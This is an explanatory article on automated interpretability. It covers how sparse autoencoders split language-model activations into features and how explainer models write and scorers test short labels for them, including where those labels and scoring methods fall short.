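# Automated labeling of single features in neural networks: what it misses about a model's concepts

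## What a feature is and why labels are written automatically

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the computations inside neural networks as well as their outputs. Automated interpretability is a group of methods within it that use one language model to write short descriptions of another's internal parts. These parts are usually features, patterns of internal activity that each tend to appear on some recognisable kind of text. The descriptions are called labels, or explanations in many papers. For example, one feature in an early layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model has the label "instances of the word 'hosted' in various contexts" in the public database Neuronpedia.

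Researchers generate millions of these labels because their methods find far more features than anyone could examine. There are so many features because of a problem with neurons.

### Activations, neurons and polysemanticity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, and this list is the layer's activation. It helps to picture the list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, often several thousand of them. (Researchers also speak of the activation of a single neuron or feature, meaning how strongly it fires on a given token.)

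Almost all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, attention blocks move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream at any layer as the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added to it.

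Inside an MLP, a simple nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This makes the individual coordinates special, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only for coordinates like these. The residual stream has none, because one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that come next without changing what the model computes.

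Some neurons stand for one thing, such as those in early layers of vision models that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short label fits that neuron, except perhaps a list. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

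### Superposition

The usual explanation is that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition and demonstrated it in a small network, which had to pass five input features of differing importance through two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network learned to keep only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

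Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is on at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on each of the other two features. Elhage and colleagues call these false readings interference. A ReLU removes the negative readings and a threshold can remove the small positive ones, so the arrangement works as long as neighbouring features seldom occur together. This is the case when features are sparse, meaning that each is nearly always off.

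A space with $n$ dimensions can have at most $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A layer with a few thousand dimensions could therefore hold a very large number of sparse features with little interference. There are too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so each neuron responds to several unrelated features.

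Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, which gives better predictions, with a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

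### A concept as a direction

If neurons are the wrong unit, something has to replace them. The standard candidate is a direction in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularising the idea in machine learning, in the form that networks represent features of their input as directions. Written out, an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is approximately a weighted sum

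$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and the number $f_i$ is the length along it, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen".

Labeling features one at a time depends heavily on this hypothesis. If a concept is a direction and its strength is a length, then one phrase per direction and one number per token are enough to report what an activation contains. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are best represented this way, from a weaker version, that only some are. The success of simple linear classifiers and of steering (changing a feature's activation during a run to see how the output changes) supports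 the weaker version. The strong version has known counterexamples, including concepts whose values lie along a curve. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also warns against always reading the length as the amount of the concept in the input, even when the direction is right.

### Sparse autoencoders

The hypothesis does not say which directions to look at. Most current work finds them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to take activations apart and put them back together. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following form, here in slightly lighter notation. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation with $D$ numbers, and let $F$ be the number of features, usually much larger than $D$. The encoder computes how strongly each feature fires:

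$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i).$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a learned vector that the encoder compares with the activation, and $b_i$ is a learned offset that acts as a threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the learned direction of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector that the decoder adds every time. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these quantities to lower the loss

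$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over a large collection of activations. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features, and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts. The length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ is there to close a loophole, since otherwise training could make every $f_i$ tiny and every $\mathbf{d}_i$ long, which lowers the penalty and changes nothing else.

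Because there are more directions than dimensions, the same activation can be written as a sum of features in infinitely many ways, and the sparsity penalty favours those that use few features. Newer designs get sparsity more directly, by keeping only the $k$ strongest features or by learning a cut-off for each feature. A transcoder has nearly the same equations, but it takes an MLP's input and learns to predict that MLP's output.

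Neither term of the loss depends on meaning or on what later layers do with the activation. Bricken and colleagues point out that downstream effects play no part in finding the features, and so use those effects as an independent check on the features.

The resulting directions at least differ from individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the features they sampled had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. They also had a language model label 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict the activity of each from its label. On average, its predictions were clearly more accurate for the features.

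Throughout the literature, "feature" can mean either an entry in an SAE's dictionary or whatever the model really represents, which the dictionary is supposed to recover. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the entries "latents" to keep the two apart. Most papers call them features, so it is easy to mistake a dictionary entry's label for a statement about the model.

### Too many to read

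Researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary. Nobody knows how many features the model itself contains, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features for most of their analysis, and into 131,072 in their largest run. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues reported dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 of these features were active on any one token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% that the features, and therefore their labels, don't cover.

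About 65% of the 34 million entries in the largest dictionary were also dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. That still leaves nearly 12 million live features for one layer of one model. At one minute each, a person working full time would need about a century to look at them all.

Public releases cover many layers of a model, which multiplies the number of features to label. *Gemma Scope 2* covers three places in every layer of five Gemma 3 models from Google. Its dictionaries have 16,000 to 256,000 features each, and up to a million at selected layers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

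Automatic labeling is older than these dictionaries. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, because manual inspection does not scale. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and suggested polysemantic neurons as one reason. SAE features were easier to label with the same procedure.

The procedure has three steps. First, a program runs the model over a large body of text and collects passages that activate the feature. Next, a language model, the explainer, reads some of these passages and writes a label. Finally, another model, the scorer, receives the label and fresh passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source pipeline for these steps and estimates that writing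 labels costs about $200 per million features.

Many of the results end up on Neuronpedia. According to its launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the site began by crowdsourcing explanations of neurons from volunteers. It later moved to hosting SAEs. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* now describes a public database of features, activations and explanations, with 8.6 million MLP neurons from ten models alongside the SAE features. The label about the word "hosted" is typical of the site's contents and was written by GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

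### Four claims in one phrase

A few words next to a feature look like a single statement. A reader can take them to make at least four:

1. The label predicts when the feature fires.
2. The label picks out this feature among the others in the dictionary.
3. The label describes what the feature does to the model's output.
4. The label names a concept that the model uses.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes similar distinctions and matches each kind of claim to the evidence it would need.

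One feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary fires on a Python function in which someone has typed the variable "right" as "rihgt". It also fires on the same bug in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents errors in code. That label is good at predicting when the feature fires, even in cases quite unlike the original typo. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. They ask for successful predictions on unseen text, including text where the feature should not fire.

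It is much less clear whether the label "errors in code" identifies this particular feature. Templeton and colleagues suspect that the model has many features for different kinds of coding error. If so, the label might fit many of them without distinguishing one from another.

Templeton and colleagues state that these tests show only that the feature activates in response to bugs, and they ran separate steering experiments to find out what it does. The model invented an error message for correct code when the feature was forced to three times its normal maximum. When the feature was forced to a strongly negative value, the model gave the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug. The feature's trigger and effect match here, but they don't always have to. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. That label would be true whether the neuron helps capitalize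 the next word or keeps count of sentences.

The claim that the label names a concept the model uses is the hardest to support, and probably the one most readers have in mind. Forcing a feature to three times its maximum puts the model in a state it may never reach on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept a well-controlled edit of this kind as evidence about the edit, but want more evidence before anyone uses it to explain the unedited computation. Templeton and colleagues have a little such evidence for a different feature, which fires on functions that add numbers. When the model worked out the result of code that performs addition, this feature was among the ten with the strongest estimated contribution.

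Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the same SAE on the same data from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features in its dictionary reappear. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not correspond to anything people have a word for. An explainer that must answer in a short English phrase will produce one even when no word fits the concept.

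## How a label is written from examples

An explainer's only information about a feature is usually a few snippets of text on which the feature fired. Whoever builds the pipeline decides where the snippets come from, how long they are and which ones to show, and each decision leaves something out of the label.

### From corpus to phrase

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure that most later pipelines follow, and used it to label the neurons of GPT-2. A program cuts a short window from each passage chosen for a feature and marks the active tokens. The program then prompts the explainer to describe what the windows have in common.

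*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reuses the original code and reports the code's settings. The table compares these settings with those Paulo and colleagues chose for SAE features.

| | Bills and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens | 10 million tokens, in stretches of 256 |
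| Shown to the explainer | the 5 excerpts with the strongest activations | 40 windows of 32 tokens, from strong to weak activations |
| Marking | a number after every token | brackets around active tokens, with their strengths listed below |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B |

The prompt that Paulo and colleagues use includes worked examples. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

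The way the prompt marked active tokens had only a small effect on label quality in tests by Lee and colleagues. Putting a number after every token makes the prompt long and hard to follow, so they tried showing the plain text with a list of the most active tokens underneath. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 writing the labels, it also raised the average score for randomly chosen neurons from 0.10 to 0.12. The score is the correlation between the real activations and those a second model predicts from the label, so the labels were poor in both formats. With GPT-4, the format made no clear difference.

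Writing and scoring labels has become much cheaper. In July 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, estimated that running it on 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost \$1,300 with Llama 3.1 or \$8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about \$200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the saving comes from scoring. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices, EleutherAI estimated that writing a million labels would cost \$3,400. Scoring them would cost another \$96,000 with Bills and colleagues' method, compared with \$2,540 with EleutherAI's own tests.

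### Text that the corpus lacks

A feature that never fires on the corpus gets no label. Paulo and colleagues worked with a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired on their 10 million tokens, and about another 15% fired at most 200 times. This was partly because the stretches of text were short. Only 5% never fired when the stretches were 1,024 tokens long, the length used to train the SAE, and the figure was 1% with a corpus closer to the SAE's training data. A smaller dictionary of 16,000 features had far fewer rarely active features, so the problem may well get worse as dictionaries grow.

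Silent features are easy to spot, but it is harder to notice when a feature fires on one kind of text in the corpus and on something quite different outside it.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron can show different patterns in different datasets. They studied BERT, an older language model from Google, and read the top sentences themselves, without an explainer. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date ("On 15 September 1940..."), and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each pattern would have made a convincing label for anyone who had looked at only one dataset. Across four datasets, the researchers counted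 an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Their explanation is that sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, and within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together. A dataset's most extreme sentences along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic, even if the direction has no meaning. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons and 82% of those for randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of lists of ten randomly chosen sentences.

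The illusion may be weaker for SAE features, which are inactive on nearly all text, than for BERT's neurons, but there is little direct evidence either way. Paulo and colleagues obtained labels of similar quality from two different corpora, but similar average scores don't show that any given feature would get the same label from both. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets, which a pipeline with a single corpus does not do.

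### Strong and weak activations

*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that Bills and colleagues used only the strongest examples because these gave better labels than random ones. But a feature's strongest activations can be unlike the rest.

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label depended on which examples the explainer was given. From the strongest examples, the explainer labeled the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. From examples across the whole range, it wrote a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television series about Buffy. The feature seems to respond to the letters at least as much as to the idea. When a scorer used the labels to judge whether new texts would activate the feature, it was right 74% of the time with the narrow label and 93% with the wide one, compared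 with 50% for guessing.

Sampling widely can also make a label worse. Another feature's strongest examples were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the label written from them scored 89% on the same test. Given examples from the whole range, the explainer missed the food theme and wrote a label about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 54%. Over more than 500 features, though, wide sampling did better on average. Labels from the strongest examples were better at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed many of the weaker activations.

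Whether a label *should* cover weak activations is less clear. EleutherAI suspects that these activations are less related to what the SAE has found, especially in small dictionaries. If so, a label that ignores them loses little. But in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) sometimes found that the behavior they wanted to explain depended on neurons firing well below their peak. In such cases, a label can accurately describe a neuron's strongest activations but not help explain the passage being studied.

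Paulo and colleagues expect a 32-token window to be too short for features that depend on distant context, and they left those features for later work.

### More than a phrase

In their prompt, Paulo and colleagues also tell the explainer to keep its answer short and not to list possible interpretations, and they allow it to skip uninformative examples. A feature with two unrelated triggers will therefore probably get a label for one of them, or a vague phrase that covers both.

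Even a feature with a single trigger can be hard to describe briefly. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A label's accuracy can also depend heavily on chance. Choi and colleagues sampled five labels for a neuron that fires on word fragments containing "ab". One was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", and its predictions had a correlation of 0.01 with the neuron's real activity. Another listed fragments such as "stab" and "LAB", and its predictions had a correlation of 0.86.

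One remedy is to give a neuron several labels. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a long description of the neuron's strongest examples that includes every plausible pattern. Another model splits the description into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings. Each group gets its own label, which a third model rewrites over about five rounds based on its score. This rewriting raised the correlations by about 0.05 to 0.10.

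Liu and colleagues found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and a little over two in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. They counted meanings by clustering phrases that a language model wrote, so the counts partly depend on how finely that model splits its descriptions, and the difference may not mean that Llama's neurons are twice as polysemantic.

### Better explainers

Since one sampled label can score 0.01 and another 0.86, it makes sense to sample many and keep the best. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They first generated 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the highest-scoring label for each. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in Llama, and they put the highest-scoring one in their database. Sampling more candidates has quickly diminishing returns,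 but 50 candidates from the fine-tuned model were as good as 150 from the original.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by humans. Choi and colleagues' labels later scored 0.61 on average for 100 neurons, against 0.55 for a human expert who saw the same examples. The comparison somewhat favors the labeling model, which tried 25 labels per neuron while the expert tried about three. The scorer had also learned from machine-written labels, but the model's labels still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, with a scorer that lacked that training. The model's labels cost 4.6 cents per neuron, including scoring, which is about 230 times what Paulo and colleagues estimate for writing a single label per feature. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels describe only the strongest activations.

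OpenAI had found that explanations scored higher when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds an explainer around this idea. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four hypotheses. For each, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature and runs it through the network. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries another sentence.

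Neuronpedia's label for one feature in Qwen3 4B was about English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and the feature did not respond to either, but it did fire on "can't". Similarly, a feature for locks in multithreaded code did not fire on "He turned the lock on the door." Ten passages that all happen to contain "can't" fit a label about "n't" contractions and a label about "can't" equally well, so an explainer that only reads those passages cannot tell which label is right.

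Han and colleagues measured how often a new sentence, written from the label alone, drove the feature above half of its peak in the original examples. At every layer they tested, SAGE did better than a Neuronpedia-style explainer that also used GPT-5. The largest gain was from 0.12 to 0.67, in a late layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Gains in predicting activations on existing text were smaller, and in one layer there was none. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since SAGE itself writes sentences to activate the feature when developing a label. The evaluation covered only ten features per layer, in four layers of three models. Each round of testing used about 26,500 tokens, while EleutherAI's pipeline needs about 1,000 to write a label.

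SAGE's labels also tend to be longer than a short phrase. The label for "can't" includes notes on spelling, punctuation and "occasional spillover". Because SAGE's hypotheses start from the ten strongest examples, it may never test a trigger that appears in none of them.

**Skipping the examples.** Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do without examples when they write a label. Their explainer gets only the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ from the SAE's decoder. They give a language model a fixed prompt asking for an explanation and, partway through its layers, add the direction to the vectors of some of the prompt's tokens:

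$$\mathbf{h}'_s = \mathbf{h}_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_s$ is the model's own vector for token $s$, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of these vectors, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition (0.2 by default). Meng and colleagues fine-tune the later layers to turn the altered vectors into a label.

The best version uses Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned on 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that had passed a quality filter. On 1,000 features left out of its training, a judge model found that its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52.3% of the time. Agreement was 56.1% on features that passed a stricter filter, and 80.5% on 200 features that the SAE's training prioritizes. Without fine-tuning, the same model's labels agreed only 1% to 3% of the time. The method works much worse in late layers, where agreement on the two larger test sets fell to about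 a quarter.

Agreement with Neuronpedia's labels is a limited goal, because those labels come from top examples and a model that learns to imitate them can learn their mistakes. Where the two disagree, SAEVerbalizer's label is sometimes better. It labeled one feature "forever", which is always the most active token in that feature's examples, while Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Since SAEVerbalizer needs no corpus, it could also label features that never fire in the available text, though nobody could check those labels against activations.

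### Still one feature at a time

None of these explainers compares a feature with its neighbours in the dictionary. SAGE can find that "negative contractions" is too broad a label for its feature by writing "won't" and getting no response, but it can't find that another feature also fires on "can't", because it measures only one. The explainers also lack information about what a feature does to the model's output unless the pipeline adds it, as Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* setting does by listing the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.

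A label also leaves out whatever else was active in the same passage. Meng and colleagues added two directions at once, one labeled "love and enthusiasm" and the other "coffee and its contexts", and SAEVerbalizer generated "love of coffee". They selected this example and the mixture was artificial, but neither label alone shows that the love was for the coffee.

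## How a label is scored

Some explainers, such as those of Choi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, use scores to select or rewrite labels as well as to grade finished ones. If a test gives high scores to the wrong kind of label, explainers built around that test will produce more labels of that kind.

In the usual tests, the scorer uses the label and some texts to predict something about a feature's activations, and a program compares the predictions with the actual activations.

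### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023 along with its labels for GPT-2. The scorer goes through a text and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The program pools the tokens of all the test texts into one long list and computes the Pearson correlation between real and predicted activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}} .$$

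Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the scorer's prediction, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages over the whole list. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction leaves $r$ unchanged, so the scorer has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

Pooling tokens across texts matters because features are inactive throughout most texts. If a feature is inactive throughout a text, no correlation can be computed for that text alone, because the feature's activation doesn't vary. In the pool, the text's tokens still count against a label that predicts activity there.

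Researchers usually test a label on a mix of random texts and the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues describe this as a shortcut, because simulation takes too much compute to run on hundreds of texts per feature. This mix biases the score toward the feature's strongest activations.

OpenAI and Lee et al. used this test to get the low scores they reported for GPT-2 neurons. Choi et al. reported much higher scores on a similar test, but they studied a different model and used a scorer trained for the task, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

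### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that should separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, rather than using it to predict how strongly the feature activates. An SAE feature is at zero on nearly all text, so a predictor could capture most of its variation by correctly predicting only whether the feature is active and guessing the same average strength whenever it is.

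In detection, the scorer receives the label and five unmarked texts in random order, and outputs 1 or 0 for each. It doesn't have to find the active token. The prompt includes a worked example with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." The sample answers are 1 for a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski, 0 for one about a defensive end, and 1 for one about a tackle and a guard. Neither the tackle nor the guard is a tight end, so the example leaves it unclear how strictly the scorer should apply a label.

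Fuzzing works the same way, except that each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the label. In EleutherAI's original setup, all the texts activated the feature. The program took seven texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range and marked the active tokens in five of them. In the other two, it marked randomly chosen inactive tokens. The scorers were very bad at spotting the wrongly marked texts, even though the marks were random, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for them.

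For both tests, EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts called positive}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{other texts called negative}}{\text{all other texts}}\right).$$

Fuzzing uses correctly and wrongly marked texts in place of activating and other texts. Ordinary accuracy is misleading when the two groups differ in size. EleutherAI's detection test had 50 activating texts and 20 others, so a scorer that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as for guessing.

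The next table compares the three tests. The costs are Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring 100 texts per feature with Llama 70B.

| Test | What the scorer predicts | Score | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | how strongly each token activates the feature | Pearson correlation | \$3,600 or \$18,700 |
| Detection | whether a text activates the feature | balanced accuracy | \$588 |
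| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens fit the label | balanced accuracy | \$676 |

The lower simulation price is for a method that gets all the predictions in a text at once from the scorer's token probabilities. Providers of the leading closed models don't give access to these probabilities, so anyone using such a model has to pay for one prediction at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs roughly ten times as much as Llama in every row. It gives the same labels higher simulation scores than Llama does, while the two models' detection and fuzzing scores have similar distributions. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the cost of the cheap tests on Llama with that of simulation on Claude, which makes simulation at least 46 times as expensive.

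Scores also depend on the scorer's ability. Smaller models give lower detection and fuzzing scores to the same labels, so a low average can result from a weak scorer or poor labels.

### Where the tests disagree

Paulo and colleagues ran all three tests on 800 labels for features of Gemma 2 9B and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and 0.44 between detection and simulation. It makes sense that the last correlation is the lowest, because simulation, like fuzzing, depends on which token is active, while detection depends on the text as a whole.

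One feature in the set had a label about verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, where guessing would have done better. The scorer correctly matched the label to "is needed" when those words were marked in a sentence. But nearly every English sentence contains a verb like that, so without the marks the scorer could not identify which sentences would activate the feature.

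Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing requires telling a marked web address from other marked words, which is much easier than predicting which pieces of the address activate the feature, as simulation requires. The label accurately describes where the feature fires in general but is of little use for locating the exact tokens.

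Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgment. People rated how well a label fitted a text on a four-point scale, for 81 labels and about 700 texts in all. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. A cheaper test, which uses the label as a search query and ranks texts by their similarity to it, had a correlation of 0.32. Paulo and colleagues recommend this test for rough sorting, at a cost of about \$50 per 100,000 features.

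These correlations are good enough for comparing large groups of labels, such as those from two prompts, but less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular label. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test, since disagreement between tests often points to what is wrong with the label, as it does for the linking verbs.

### Scoring a label for an effect

A label can also describe what a feature does to the model's output, and Paulo and colleagues define intervention scoring for labels of this kind. They have the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once while steering with the feature. The scorer then reads each continuation, and a program computes how probable the scorer finds the label afterwards. The score is the average difference

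$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big],$$

where $z$ is the label and $p$ is the probability that the scorer gives it. A positive score means that the label is easier to guess from the steered text. Steering hard enough can force the model into the same output every time, and that output is easy to describe whatever the feature is. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only between interventions of equal strength, measured by how far each one shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

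### The SAEBench score

Researchers who design SAEs average label scores over many features and treat the average as a measure of how interpretable the whole dictionary is. The standard version comes from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight measures for comparing SAEs.

SAEBench scores labels with a small detection test that covers 1,000 features per SAE and uses GPT-4o mini as the judge. For each feature, the judge gets 14 texts: ten random ones, the two with the strongest activations, and two drawn at random but weighted toward stronger activations. The score is simply the fraction of correct answers.

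Plain accuracy gives higher scores than Paulo and colleagues' tests would. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a judge that always answers no gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. A label that fits only two of the four activating texts, and none of the others, gets 0.86, while its balanced accuracy would be 0.75.

Differences between SAEs are small, as expected when so much of the scale goes unused. Karvonen and colleagues note that label scores have often failed to distinguish between SAE designs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) repeats the point, citing a comment from Anthropic's team that most variants perform about equally well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines reach an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited SAEBench's quality measures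 and found that two that don't involve labels were unfit for use, while the others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

The score remains in wide use. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, computed it for 90 SAEs trained on three language models and compared it with how well each SAE's features worked for steering. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.30, so if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with the higher score is also better for steering about 65% of the time. If there were no relationship, this would be 50%.

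### Why broad labels score well

The choice of texts that *don't* activate the feature can change a score as much as the label does. Suppose a feature has the label "cold weather", and the scorer sees 10 texts that activate it and 10 random texts that don't. The scorer answers yes to 9 of the activating texts and 2 of the random ones. The balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{9}{10}+\tfrac{8}{10}\right)=0.85 .$$

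Now replace the random texts with 10 about heat waves and the changing seasons, which don't activate the feature either. The scorer answers yes to 5 of them, and the score falls to

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{9}{10}+\tfrac{5}{10}\right)=0.70 .$$

The feature, label and scorer are the same as before. Hard negatives are texts that resemble the label but don't activate the feature, such as the ones about heat and seasons.

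A vaguer label can score higher than a more precise one when the negatives are random. Given the label "weather", the scorer might answer yes for all 10 activating texts and for the same 2 random ones, which gives the label a score of 0.90. A pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring candidate would select it over "cold weather". With the hard negatives, the scorer might answer yes for 9 of the 10, and the score for "weather" would drop to 0.55.

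In EleutherAI's terms, a test with random negatives measures recall well (the share of activating texts that a label picks out) but measures precision poorly (the share of picked texts that activate the feature). Paulo and colleagues explain that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so random negatives cover many different topics and seldom include a near miss. For example, if a feature fires on a word only in one context, random negatives will almost never include the same word in another context.

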